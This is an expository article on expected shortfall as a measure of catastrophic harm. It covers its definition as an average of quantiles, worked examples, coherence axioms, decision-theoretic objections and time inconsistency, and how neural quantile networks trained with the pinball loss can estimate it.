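# Estimating Expected Shortfall for Catastrophic Harm with Learned Quantile Models

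## What is expected shortfall and how is it computed?

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss across the worst possible outcomes, such as the worst 5% or the worst 1%. Banks compute it for their trading portfolios, and most of the literature on it comes from finance. The definition also applies to losses other than money, such as deaths in an epidemic or homes flooded by a storm.

Expected shortfall (ES) is hard to estimate for catastrophes because there are usually few records of the worst 1% of outcomes. One approach uses the fact that ES equals an average of quantiles, such as the loss that only 1% of outcomes exceed. A neural network called a learned quantile model can be trained to estimate quantiles for many situations and probability levels. Each request for such an estimate is a quantile query. Averaging the estimates over the top levels gives an estimate of ES. Its accuracy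 depends on the network, the averaging, and above all the amount of data behind the most extreme quantiles. For a simple loss, ES can be computed without a network in a few lines of arithmetic.

### Losses, quantiles and the tail

Let the loss L measure how bad an outcome is, with larger values for worse outcomes. L is random until the outcome is known, and its distribution function F gives the probability F(x) that L is at most x. The quantile at level τ, written q(τ), is the smallest x for which F(x) is at least τ. In finance, this quantile is called value at risk (VaR). The tail of interest here is the upper tail, which contains the losses beyond some high quantile.

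Take a hazard that in a given year costs 1,000 with probability 0.4%, 50 with probability 2%, and otherwise nothing.

| Loss x | Probability of exactly x | F(x) | Levels τ at which q(τ) = x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.6% | 0.976 | up to 0.976 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.996 | above 0.976, up to 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 1 | above 0.996 |

The quantile at level 0.99 is 50, because 0.99 falls in the middle row.

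### Averaging the quantiles

Expected shortfall at level α is the average of all the quantiles from α up to 1:

ES(α) = (1/(1−α)) × ∫ q(τ) dτ, with τ running from α to 1.

The integral adds up the quantiles from level α to 1, and dividing by 1−α, the width of that range, gives their average. For the hazard above, with α = 0.99, the quantile is 50 from level 0.99 to 0.996 and 1,000 from 0.996 to 1. The integral is therefore 0.006 × 50 + 0.004 × 1,000 = 4.3, and dividing by 0.01 gives an ES of 430. At α = 0, the formula averages over all levels, so ES equals the ordinary mean, which is 5 here.

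Averaging the quantiles of L over the top 1% of levels gives the average of the worst 1% of outcomes. This is because the quantile at a level drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has the same distribution as L, so restricting the level to the top 1% restricts the outcomes to the worst 1%.

In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) call this average of quantiles the most fundamental formulation of the measure, but they arrive at it from a simpler procedure, which is to sort a large number of outcomes and average the worst 1%. In 10,000 typical years, the hazard produces about 40 losses of 1,000 and 200 losses of 50. The worst 100 years then contain all 40 of the large losses and 60 of the small ones. These total 43,000, so the average is again 430.

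This recipe works for any loss with a finite mean. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) prove in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that the average of the worst outcomes converges to ES with probability 1 as independent outcomes accumulate. Estimates of the quantile don't always converge. For example, level 0.996 is exactly on the border between two rows of the table. The obvious estimate of the quantile there is the loss at the cut-off in the sorted list, which keeps switching between 50 and 1,000 however long the record becomes, while the average of the worst 0.4% converges to 1,000.

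### When ES is not the mean loss beyond the quantile

ES is often described as the mean loss given that the loss exceeds the quantile q(α). This is exact when the loss is continuous, meaning that no single value has positive probability. The loss then exceeds q(α) with probability exactly 1−α, and ES is the mean over that share.

It fails for the hazard because 2% of the probability lies exactly at the quantile, 50. The event "loss of at least 50" has a probability of 2.4%, well over 1%, and the mean loss given that event is 5/0.024, or about 208. The event "loss above 50" has a probability of only 0.4%, and the mean loss given that event is 1,000. The worst 1% consists of the 0.4% of outcomes with a loss of 1,000 and another 0.6% with a loss of 50, so it includes only some of the losses of 50.

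The lump has to be split, and the definition in Acerbi and Tasche's 2002 paper does this explicitly. They work with profits and the lower tail; for losses it becomes

ES(α) = (1/(1−α)) × { E[L × 1(L ≥ q)] − q × (P(L ≥ q) − (1−α)) }, where q = q(α).

Here 1(L ≥ q) equals 1 when the loss is at least q and 0 otherwise, so the first term sums the losses at or above the quantile, weighted by probability. The second term subtracts the part of the lump that falls outside the worst 1−α. This gives 5 − 50 × (0.024 − 0.01) = 4.3, and dividing by 0.01 gives 430 again.

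*Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) gives an equivalent form that is easier to remember. ES is a weighted average of the quantile and the mean of the losses strictly above it, with weight λ = (F(q) − α)/(1 − α) on the quantile. For the hazard, λ = 0.006/0.01 = 0.6, so ES = 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 430.

How much the splitting matters depends on the level:

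| Level α | Quantile | Mean loss, given at least the quantile | ES | Mean loss, given more than the quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50 | 208 | 240 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 208 | 430 | 1,000 |
| 0.995 | 50 | 208 | 810 | 1,000 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | undefined |

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) show in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* that ES always lies between the two conditional means when both exist. It equals the lower one if losses at or above the quantile have a total probability of exactly 1−α, or if no loss larger than the quantile is possible. It equals the upper one if F(q) is exactly α. Otherwise all three differ. In the table, both conditional means stay constant between α = 0.98 and 0.995, and the lower one then jumps from 208 to 1,000 as α passes 0.996. ES rises without a jump because it is a continuous function of α for any distribution.

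This issue comes up whenever someone computes ES from a finite sample, because any list of simulated scenarios or recorded disasters is a set of lumps of probability. Sarykalin and colleagues work through the case of six equally likely scenarios. At α = 2/3, the tail holds exactly two scenarios, and ES is the average of the two worst losses. At α = 7/12, the tail holds two and a half scenarios, so the two worst losses each get a weight of 2/5 and the third worst gets 1/5.

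### A heavy-tailed loss with a closed form

Three possible values are too few to stand in for a catastrophe whose size has no obvious ceiling. A more useful standard example is a Pareto loss, a distribution in which the probability of exceeding x falls off as a power of x. Let that probability be 1/x² for every x from 1 upward. Setting 1/x² equal to 1−τ and solving for x gives the quantile:

q(τ) = (1−τ)^(−1/2).

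To get ES, write u for 1−τ. The integral of q from α to 1 becomes the integral of u^(−1/2) from 0 to 1−α, which is 2 × (1−α)^(1/2). Dividing by 1−α leaves

ES(α) = 2 × (1−α)^(−1/2) = 2 × q(α).

So ES is twice the quantile at every level. At 0.99, the quantile is 10 and ES is 20. At 0.999, the quantile is about 31.6 and ES is about 63.2. Because the loss is continuous, ES here is also the mean loss beyond the quantile.

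The factor of two comes from the exponent. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018) derive the general case in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*. If the probability of exceeding x falls as 1/x^a, with a greater than 1, ES is a/(a−1) times the quantile. In terms of the tail index ξ = 1/a, which is larger for heavier tails, the factor is 1/(1−ξ). The standard example has ξ = 1/2, so its factor is two. With ξ = 0.8, ES would be five times the quantile. When ξ reaches 1, the mean is infinite and so is ES at every level below 1, although the quantile at each of those levels is still finite.

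An exponential loss has a light tail, with the probability of exceeding x shrinking by a constant factor for each unit increase in x. Norton and colleagues show that its ES equals the quantile plus the mean. With a mean of 2, the same as the Pareto loss in the standard example, its 0.99 quantile is 9.2 and its ES is 11.2, compared with 10 and 20 for the Pareto loss. At the 0.999 level, the exponential loss has a quantile of 13.8 and an ES of 15.8, so the gap is still 2, while the gap for the Pareto loss has grown to more than 30.

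### Names and conventions

Expected shortfall (ES) has several other names. The most common is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999). That paper treats only continuous losses and computes the measure by solving a minimisation problem. Acerbi and Tasche's 2002 paper proves that the general version of CVaR is the same quantity as ES. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) traces the name "average value at risk" to Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied. This name describes the integral literally, since the quantiles in it are values at risk. Norton and colleagues use "superquantile" as the counterpart of "quantile" outside finance.

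Other names are less reliable as synonyms for ES. In 1999, Rockafellar and Uryasev listed "mean excess loss", "mean shortfall" and "tail VaR" as further names for CVaR, but three years later they gave the three terms different meanings. Mean shortfall was the mean of the losses strictly above the quantile, tail VaR (tail value at risk) was the mean of the losses at or above it, and mean excess loss was the mean shortfall minus the quantile. For the hazard at level 0.99, mean shortfall is 1,000, tail VaR is 208, mean excess loss is 950 and ES is 430. Mean excess loss differs from ES even for a continuous loss. In the standard example at 0.99, it is 10, half of ES. Some writers still use tail value at risk as a synonym for ES, so readers need the formula to know what the term means in a given text.

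Acerbi and Tasche also objected to the word "conditional", because it suggests that expected shortfall is the mean loss under some condition on the loss, and such a condition doesn't always exist. For the hazard, any condition on the loss includes either all the losses of 50 or none of them, so none can select exactly the worst 1%.

Sign and tail conventions cause more practical errors than the names do. Much of the finance literature, including both of Acerbi and Tasche's papers, measures outcomes as profit, so the bad outcomes are in the lower tail and α is the probability of that tail. Their ES at level 0.01 for a profit is the ES at level 0.99 for the corresponding loss. Converting between the two conventions requires flipping the sign of the outcomes and replacing α with 1−α. A smaller α therefore means a more extreme tail in their convention but a less extreme one in the loss convention.

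Sarykalin and colleagues define loss as positive and α as a level near 1, but they quote the lower-tail formula unchanged, as an average of values at risk over levels from 0 to α. Under their definitions, with α = 0.99, this formula averages the mildest 99% of outcomes instead of the worst 1%. For the hazard, it would return about 0.7.

### Origin and use in regulation

Tail averages are older than any of these names. Rockafellar and Uryasev point to similar measures in stochastic programming, the branch of optimisation that deals with random quantities, and to growing use among insurers. In *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001) present their measure as a version of one from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large events. A 1997 article by Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath brought tail averages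 to the centre of finance by listing the properties a sensible risk measure should have. Value at risk, by then the standard at nearly every bank, lacked one of these properties. The search for a replacement produced CVaR and the modern definition of ES within about four years.

Regulators later replaced value at risk (VaR) with ES for some purposes. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for the capital that banks hold against losses. Its *Internal models approach* requires a bank that uses its own models for market risk to compute ES daily at a level of 97.5%, which is the average over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. For a normally distributed loss, this is 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, almost the same as the 99% quantile, which is 2.33 above. For the standard example, ES at 97.5% is 12.6 and the 99% quantile is 10. The same rules still use VaR, at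 99.9% over one year, for the risk that a borrower defaults. The glossary in the Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk* describes ES as the average of all potential losses exceeding the VaR, which would give 1,000 instead of 430 for the hazard at level 0.99.

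## Why average the worst cases instead of using the mean, a quantile or the maximum?

The mean, a high quantile and the maximum are the obvious alternatives to ES for describing a dangerous loss in one number. Each stays the same under some change that matters a great deal in a catastrophe. The table below starts from the hazard that causes a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.4% and a loss of 50 with probability 2%.

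| Loss | Mean | 99% quantile | Maximum | ES at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard | 5 | 50 | 1,000 | 430 |
| Large loss ten times bigger | 41 | 50 | 10,000 | 4,030 |
| Large loss ten times rarer | 1.4 | 50 | 1,000 | 88 |
| Certain loss of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The quantile doesn't change when the large loss becomes ten times bigger or ten times rarer. The maximum doesn't change when the large loss becomes rarer, and it is infinite for a loss without a ceiling, such as the standard example. The mean is 5 for both the hazard and a guaranteed loss of 5. ES is different in all four rows. Gagne and Dayan (2021) point out in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* that ES moves from the mean to the worst case as α rises from 0 towards 1.

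### The coherence axioms

The properties that Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath asked of a sensible risk measure come down to four axioms, and a measure that satisfies all of them is coherent. For a risk measure ρ and any losses L and M, they are:

- Monotonicity: if L is never larger than M, then ρ(L) ≤ ρ(M).
- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss c adds c to the risk, so ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c.
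- Positive homogeneity: scaling the loss scales the risk, so ρ(hL) = hρ(L) for h > 0.
- Subadditivity: ρ(L + M) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(M), so combining two losses never creates extra risk.

Acerbi and Tasche prove that ES is coherent for every loss distribution with a finite mean. A quantile satisfies every axiom except subadditivity. For example, if two independent hazards each cause a loss of 100 with probability 0.9%, each has a 99% quantile of 0, because 0.9% is less than 1%. The probability that at least one causes a loss is 1.79%, so the 99% quantile of the total is 100, which is more than the sum of the separate quantiles.

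ES doesn't do this. The ES of one hazard is 0.009 × 100/0.01 = 90. For the pair, the worst 1% of outcomes consists of a 0.0081% chance of losing 200 and a 0.9919% chance of losing 100, so the ES is about 100.8, well below the 180 obtained by adding the two hazards' separate ES values.

A regulator who checked hazards one at a time against the 99% quantile could approve any number of them. A hundred independent hazards of this kind would all pass with a quantile of 0, even though the chance that at least one of them strikes is about 60%. The problem arises for rare, large losses, but not for jointly normal losses, whose quantiles above the median are subadditive. In 2001, Acerbi and Tasche wrote that it is useless and dangerous to speak of non-coherent risk measures.

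### ES as a worst-case mean

ES can also be computed by changing the probabilities instead of averaging the quantiles. Imagine an opponent who shifts probability towards the worse outcomes, but who may not raise any outcome's probability by a factor of more than 1/(1−α). The highest mean loss that the opponent can reach is ES. This is the dual form:

ES(α) = max E_Q[L], over all distributions Q that give no outcome more than 1/(1−α) times its original probability.

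At α = 0.99, the factor is 100. For the hazard in the table, the opponent raises the probability of losing 1,000 from 0.4% to 40%. The remaining 60% goes to the loss of 50, which is within that loss's ceiling of 200%. This gives a mean of 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 50 = 430, as before.

Acerbi and Tasche prove a closely related result about the worst conditional expectation, which is the highest mean loss given any event with a probability above 1−α. Its value depends on how finely the model describes the world. If the model contains only the hazard's three outcomes, the worst such event is "a loss of at least 50", and the mean loss given that event is 208. If the model also records, say, the hour of each loss, an event can include only some of the losses of 50, and the value rises to 430. ES is the largest value this measure can take across all such models.

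Subadditivity follows directly from the dual form. The opponent must choose a single set of probabilities for the sum of two losses but can choose a different set for each loss taken separately, so the two separate expected shortfalls add up to at least the expected shortfall of the sum.

The mean and the maximum have the same form as ES, but with different limits on the factor by which the opponent can multiply the probability of any outcome. If the limit is 1, the opponent can change nothing and the result is the mean, and if there is no limit, the result is the maximum. Both are coherent, so coherence alone gives no reason to prefer ES to either.

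### Axioms that only ES satisfies

Wang and Zitikis (2020), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall*, look for axioms that do single out ES. They keep monotonicity and add three others. Two of these are law invariance, which requires the risk to depend only on the distribution of the loss, and prudence, which requires that when approximations converge to the true loss, their risk values don't converge to less than the true risk.

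The remaining axiom, "no reward for concentration", separates ES from quantiles. An event is a tail event of a loss if every value the loss takes during the event is at least as large as every value it takes outside it. The axiom requires some stress event A, such as a financial crisis, for which ρ(L + M) = ρ(L) + ρ(M) whenever A is a tail event of both L and M. Losses that peak together therefore get no discount for diversification. Wang and Zitikis prove, for losses with a finite mean, that a measure with ρ(1) = 1 satisfies all four axioms exactly when it is ES at level 1 − P(A). Subadditivity follows without being assumed.

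An example from Wang and Zitikis shows how a quantile can miss large losses that occur together. Suppose an event A has probability 1%, and two losses both equal 1 when it occurs. Otherwise, one loss is a random number U between 0 and 1, and the other is 1 − U. Each loss has a 99% quantile of 1. The total is 2 when A occurs and 1 when it doesn't, so its 99% quantile is also 1. ES, however, is 1 for each loss and 2 for the total. Wang and Zitikis also find shared tail events in real data. The S&P 500, the NASDAQ and the Dow Jones index had their six worst days of 2009 on the same dates.

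The mean satisfies every axiom except prudence, and it fails prudence only because Wang and Zitikis allow gains as well as losses. For example, a bet that pays k with probability 1/k has a mean loss of −1 for every k, but as k grows it approaches a bet that pays nothing, whose mean loss is 0. Harms such as deaths are never negative, so the mean satisfies all four axioms for them.

*Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) calls "no reward for concentration" quite a strong property, because it treats risk values as amounts that can be added. That suits capital requirements, but not cases where risks only need to be ranked. The paper replaces it with concentration aversion, which requires the total to be at least as risky when the losses share the tail event as when they don't, if the distribution of each loss stays fixed. The measures with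 this property are functions of ES and the mean. An equal-weight average of the two qualifies, and again only prudence excludes it. For pure harms, then, these axioms allow some weight on the mean.

### The independence objection

A rule for choosing between actions has to meet requirements that a rule for setting bank capital doesn't. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, assigns a utility to each outcome and recommends the action with the highest mean utility. One of its axioms, independence, requires that if one lottery is at least as good as another, it remains so after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third lottery (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, 2022).

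ES violates the independence axiom. At α = 0.9, a certain loss of 10 has an ES of 10, and a 10% chance of losing 50 has an ES of 50, so the certain loss is better. Now suppose there is a 90% chance of no loss and a 10% chance of facing the original option. The certain loss becomes a 10% chance of losing 10, which still has an ES of 10. The gamble becomes a 1% chance of losing 50, which has an ES of 0.01 × 50/0.1 = 5, so the gamble is now better.

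The argument against such a reversal is that the choice matters only in 10% of cases, and in those cases the options are the original ones. In the other 90%, nothing happens whichever option the person chose. Expected utility theory can also allow for caution about disasters without any reversal, by making utility fall faster as losses grow, so that a loss of 50 can be more than five times as bad as a loss of 10.

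When the losses are deaths, that remedy implies that the thousandth death matters more than the first, but someone may count every death equally and still want to avoid the chance of a very bad outcome. Ordinary preferences violate independence too. In the Allais paradox, most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. They also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. They aren't evidence for ES in particular, because no level α produces both choices if the loss is the amount by which a prize falls short of $5 million.

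### Rank-dependent and risk-weighted theories

Some theories of choice deliberately drop the independence axiom. *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (Yaari, 1987) requires independence for mixtures of payments instead of mixtures of probabilities. The Experimental Economics Center describes a mixture of payments as an average of two gambles' inverse distribution functions, which is the same as averaging the gambles quantile by quantile. ES satisfies this version of the axiom because it is an average of quantiles. Wang and Zitikis note that a preference in Yaari's theory is risk-averse exactly when a mixture of ES at different levels represents it.

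The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory combines utilities with a risk function r, where r(p) is the weight given to the best share p of outcomes. It starts with the worst utility and adds each step up to the next-better utility, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is expected utility. With utility equal to minus the loss, and r(p) equal to 0 for p up to α and (p − α)/(1 − α) above it, the result is minus ES.

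The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires only that r never decrease, which admits ES as an extreme case. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, requires r to be strictly increasing, which excludes ES. There is good reason for the stricter condition, because ES can rank two options equally when one is clearly worse. If two options each have a 10% chance of losing 50, but otherwise one loses nothing and the other loses 49, both have an ES of 50 at α = 0.9. Nobody should be indifferent between them, and giving the mean a little weight removes the tie.

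Pettigrew motivates risk-weighting with a birdwatcher who values every new species equally. One reserve offers 49 new species for certain, and another offers an equal chance of 100 or none. Expected utility theory requires choosing the gamble, because it yields 50 new species on average, but choosing the 49 seems reasonable. Any risk function with r(1/2) below 0.49 permits that choice.

He then applies the same theory to human extinction. A donor can pay to lower the probability of extinction in the next century by 1 in 100,000, pay to raise it by the same amount, or do nothing. If humanity survives, there is a small chance of a long happy future (utility 10^19) and a chance a hundred times smaller of a long miserable one (utility −10^19). Lowering the probability of extinction has the highest expected utility. But with r(p) = p^k and k above 1.5, which is only moderate risk aversion, raising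 it ranks highest because that makes the miserable future less likely.

Pettigrew doesn't endorse this result. He expects many readers to treat it as a refutation of the longtermists' values or ethics, and he remains agnostic. On his numbers, ES gives the same ranking at any α from 0.0001 to 0.9999, because the long happy future has a probability of 0.00001 and falls entirely within the best outcomes, which ES excludes. But the result depends on what counts as a loss. If only extinction counted, the miserable future would no longer count as a loss, and expected utility, Pettigrew's risk functions and ES at any level up to 0.99 would all favour prevention. At 0.999, ES would be the same for all three choices, because extinction has a probability of about 1% and would make up all of the worst 0.1% of outcomes whatever the donor did.

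### Rare harms and the choice of α

For rare harms, ES is less cautious than it looks. Suppose an action causes harm with probability at most 1−α and otherwise causes none. Every quantile up to level α is then 0, so the integral from α to 1 contains the entire mean, and

ES(α) = E[L]/(1−α).

Dividing every mean by the same number doesn't change their order, so ES ranks such actions as the mean does. For example, a 0.9% chance of 1,000 deaths has a mean of 9 and an ES at 0.99 of 900, while a 0.001% chance of 800,000 deaths has a mean of 8 and an ES of 800. ES therefore ranks the action that could kill 800,000 people as safer. Using ES instead of the mean adds no caution about the largest disasters here. The same formula explains the reversal in the independence example, where mixing in the 90% chance of no loss made both harms rare enough for ES to follow the mean.

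When only one size of loss x is possible, with probability p, ES is x times p/(1−α), or simply x if that ratio exceeds 1. For a loss of 100, this gives:

| Probability of the loss | Mean | ES at 0.9 | ES at 0.99 | ES at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

ES rises in proportion to the probability of the loss, like the mean, until it reaches 100. Above that probability, it stays at 100, like the maximum. At α = 0.999, a safety measure that cut the probability from 10% to 0.1% would therefore leave ES unchanged. α sets the probability at which ES switches from one behaviour to the other. To rank harms with a probability of around 1 in 10,000 differently from the mean, α must be above 0.9999, where data are usually scarce.

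The level also means little without a time period. A hazard that causes a loss of 100 with probability 0.9% each year has a one-year ES of 90 at the 0.99 level. Over ten independent years, the mean loss grows tenfold, from 0.9 to 9, but ES grows only to about 136.

The choice of α doesn't affect the ranking when one loss has an ES no higher than another's at every level. Wang and Zitikis note that this happens exactly when the first loss is better in the sense of second-order stochastic dominance, so every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser agrees with the ranking. It therefore helps to compute ES for both actions across all levels and check whether the curves cross. The curves for the certain loss of 10 and the 10% chance of losing 50 cross at α = 0.5. After both are mixed with the 90% chance of no loss, they cross at 0.95. The order reversed at α = 0.9 because that level lies between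 the two crossings.

If the curves do cross, α expresses an attitude to risk, and the people affected may have different attitudes. Pettigrew imagines that the leader of eight roped climbers must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous section. Five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because a choice that could harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. But he doesn't give the most cautious a veto. He thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable people find the danger too great.

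### Inconsistency over time

Violating independence causes practical problems when decisions come in stages. Suppose a volcano above a town has a 10% chance of starting to tremble this year. If it does, the authorities can evacuate and take a sure loss of 10, or stay and face a 10% chance of an eruption with a loss of 50. They compare the options using ES at α = 0.9.

At the start of the year, a plan to evacuate if the tremors begin has a 10% chance of losing 10, so its ES is 10. A plan to stay has a 1% chance of losing 50, so its ES is 5, and the authorities choose it. Once the tremors begin, evacuating has an ES of 10 and staying has an ES of 50, so they evacuate, even though their original plan already allowed for tremors. This breaks the usual consistency requirement that a strategy that is optimal at the start should remain optimal at every later stage. *Decomposability and time consistency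 of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) relates this requirement to Bellman's principle of optimality.

Authorities who expect to change their minds later have a reason to avoid information. If they have a seismometer, they will evacuate when it detects tremors, and that plan has an ES of 10 as evaluated today. If they don't have one, they will stay, with an ES of 5. By this measure, they should accept a certain extra loss of up to 5 to avoid having the instrument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists refusing free information among the standard objections to theories that give up independence, though it describes inconsistency over time as the most widely discussed.

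A limit on ES can fail in a similar way. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) gives an example of a plan that breaks the limit at the first stage but meets it in every situation that could arise at the second. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (2021) finds that a single ES calculation at the start understates the capital needed by 6% in a two-stage example of hedging a stock option.

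Gagne and Dayan describe two fixes. One is to keep judging outcomes from the starting point and adjust the level as events unfold. The tremors had a 10% probability, so the outcomes that follow them make up the entire worst 10% that ES at 0.9 averages. Once the tremors begin, the adjusted level is 0, so the authorities compare the means, which are 5 for staying and 10 for evacuating. They keep to the plan, but they have to drop all their caution when the danger becomes real.

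The other repair, nested ES, works backwards and applies ES at each stage to the ES values of the next. After the tremors, evacuating has an ES of 10 and staying has an ES of 50. At the start, when there is only a 10% chance of facing either, the ES values are still 10 and 50, so the authorities plan to evacuate and later do so. The drawback is that caution compounds with each stage. If a disaster requires five successive steps, each with a 10% probability, its probability is 1 in 100,000, yet nested ES at 0.9 treats it as certain. In one of Gagne and Dayan's examples, a planner using nested ES accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

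No measure like ES can depend only on the distribution of the final loss and also be consistent over time. In *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) study measures that depend only on that distribution and give positive risk to every possible loss. They prove that even with two periods, such a measure is consistent over time only if it is of the entropic type, (1/γ) × log E[exp(γL)], which includes the mean and the maximum as limits. The theorem does not apply to nested ES, which also depends on when information arrives.

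*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) uses the entropic measure to price AI agents' actions one by one. The measure ranks losses as an expected-utility maximiser would, so it also satisfies independence. But it doesn't help with heavy-tailed losses. In the standard example, the mean of exp(γL) is infinite for every positive γ, so the entropic measure is infinite too, while ES is twice the quantile.

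## How does a neural network learn to answer quantile queries?

A learned quantile model trains on records that each pair a situation x, such as a river's level and the week's rainfall forecast, with the loss L that followed. The network learns quantiles from these records by minimizing the pinball loss, a penalty whose average is lowest when the network's answer is the quantile. This works even though the records contain no quantiles and most situations occur only once, which rules out finding quantiles by sorting the past losses for each situation.

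### The pinball loss

For a level τ, an answer q and an outcome L, the pinball loss is

- τ × (L − q) if the outcome is at or above the answer
- (1 − τ) × (q − L) if the outcome is below the answer.

The quantile loss weights underestimates and overestimates equally at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.999, it weights each unit of underestimation by 0.999 and each unit of overestimation by 0.001, so an underestimate adds 999 times as much loss as an overestimate of the same size.

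To find where the average cost is lowest, imagine raising q slightly. Every outcome above q then costs τ less per unit of increase, and every outcome below q costs 1 − τ more. Outcomes fall below q with probability F(q), so the average cost changes at the rate

(1 − τ) × F(q) − τ × (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

This slope is negative while F(q) is less than τ, so raising the answer lowers the expected loss. The slope is positive once F(q) exceeds τ, so the minimum is where F(q) reaches τ, which is the quantile q(τ).

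Suppose a hazard causes harm of 1,000 with probability 0.4%, harm of 50 with probability 2%, and otherwise no harm. At τ = 0.99, the slope of the average training loss is 0.976 − 0.99 = −0.014 for answers between 0 and 50, and 0.996 − 0.99 = 0.006 for answers between 50 and 1,000. The average loss falls from 4.95 at 0 to 4.25 at 50, then rises to 9.95 at 1,000, so the best answer is 50, the 99% quantile. At τ = 0.996, the slope between 50 and 1,000 is zero, so all answers in that range give the same average loss and training does not favor any of them.

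A network's answer depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeatedly takes a batch of records, computes their average pinball loss, and shifts the weights to lower it. At τ = 0.999, a record with a loss above the answer pushes it up with a force of 0.999, while a record with a loss below the answer pushes it down with a force of 0.001. Near the right answer, only about one record in a thousand pushes upward, so the result depends on very few records.

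The slope of the pinball loss jumps at L = q, and some researchers smooth this corner to make training easier, but smoothing does not always reduce the error. *ConquerNet* (2026) compares three kinds of smoothing with the plain loss on simulated data with 1,000 records. At level 0.95, all three reduced the error in one simulated model, from 0.63 with the plain loss to as little as 0.56, and all three increased it in another, from 0.51. With the plain loss, the error at 0.95 was about three times the error at the median in both models.

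### One output for each level

The simplest design uses a fixed list of levels, such as 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The network turns x into a list of numbers called features, and a final layer turns these into one answer per level. Training calculates the pinball loss for each answer at its own level, using the same outcome L, and adds up the losses. In *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network*, Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025) minimise an average of these losses, typically with evenly spaced levels.

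In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) set out to improve a network whose quantile levels are fixed at the midpoints of equal intervals between 0 and 1. This even spacing is poorly suited to catastrophes because, with 200 outputs, the highest level would be only 0.9975. A designer can add higher levels by hand, but a query between two levels still needs interpolation, and the network has no output for a query above the highest one.

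### The level as an input

An implicit quantile network takes τ as an input and returns a single answer, so a user can ask for any level. Dabney and colleagues designed it for programs that learn to play Atari games, where the uncertain quantity is the future score. It has four steps:

1. A function ψ turns the situation x into a list of features.
2. A function φ turns the level τ into a list of the same length.
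3. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry.
4. A function f turns the product into the answer.

The second step is the cosine embedding. Entry j of φ(τ) is

φ_j(τ) = max(0, b_j + Σ w_ij × cos(πiτ)), with i running from 0 to 63,

where the w_ij and b_j are weights learned in training. A single number between 0 and 1 would give the later layers little to work with. The cosines turn it into 64 signals, some of which change slowly with τ and others quickly. Even the fastest changes little at the very top, from −0.98 at τ = 0.999 to −1 at τ = 1, so the embedding hardly distinguishes the most extreme levels.

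For recorded losses, the training loop is short:

```
repeat until the average cost stops falling:
    take a batch of records (x, L)
    for each record:
        draw τ at random between 0 and 1
        q = f(ψ(x) * φ(τ))        # entry-by-entry product
        if L >= q:  cost = τ * (L - q)
        else:       cost = (1 - τ) * (q - L)
    shift the weights of ψ, φ and f to lower the average cost
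```

Over many batches, the random draws cover the whole range of levels. The network uses the same weights for all levels, so training on a record at one level also affects the answers at neighbouring ones. In the game-playing version, part of each outcome is the network's own estimate of the score still to come, and the pinball loss is smoothed. Dabney and colleagues tried 1, 8, 32 and 64 draws of τ per update and found that eight gave most of the long-term benefit. If the draws at query time come only from the worst levels, the average of the answers estimates ES.

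Across 57 games, the median score was 218% of the human level, compared with 193% for the fixed-level network. But a higher game score doesn't show that the quantiles are more accurate. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (Erdmann, Bentsen and colleagues, 2025) tested the quantiles themselves, using forecasts of sunlight in Norway up to 36 hours ahead. It measured how far the share of outcomes inside each forecast interval was from the intended share. The average gap was 5.2 percentage points for a network with 11 fixed levels and 7.5 points for one with τ as an input. The more flexible network was therefore less accurate, at least between levels 0.025 and 0.975, the only range the paper tested.

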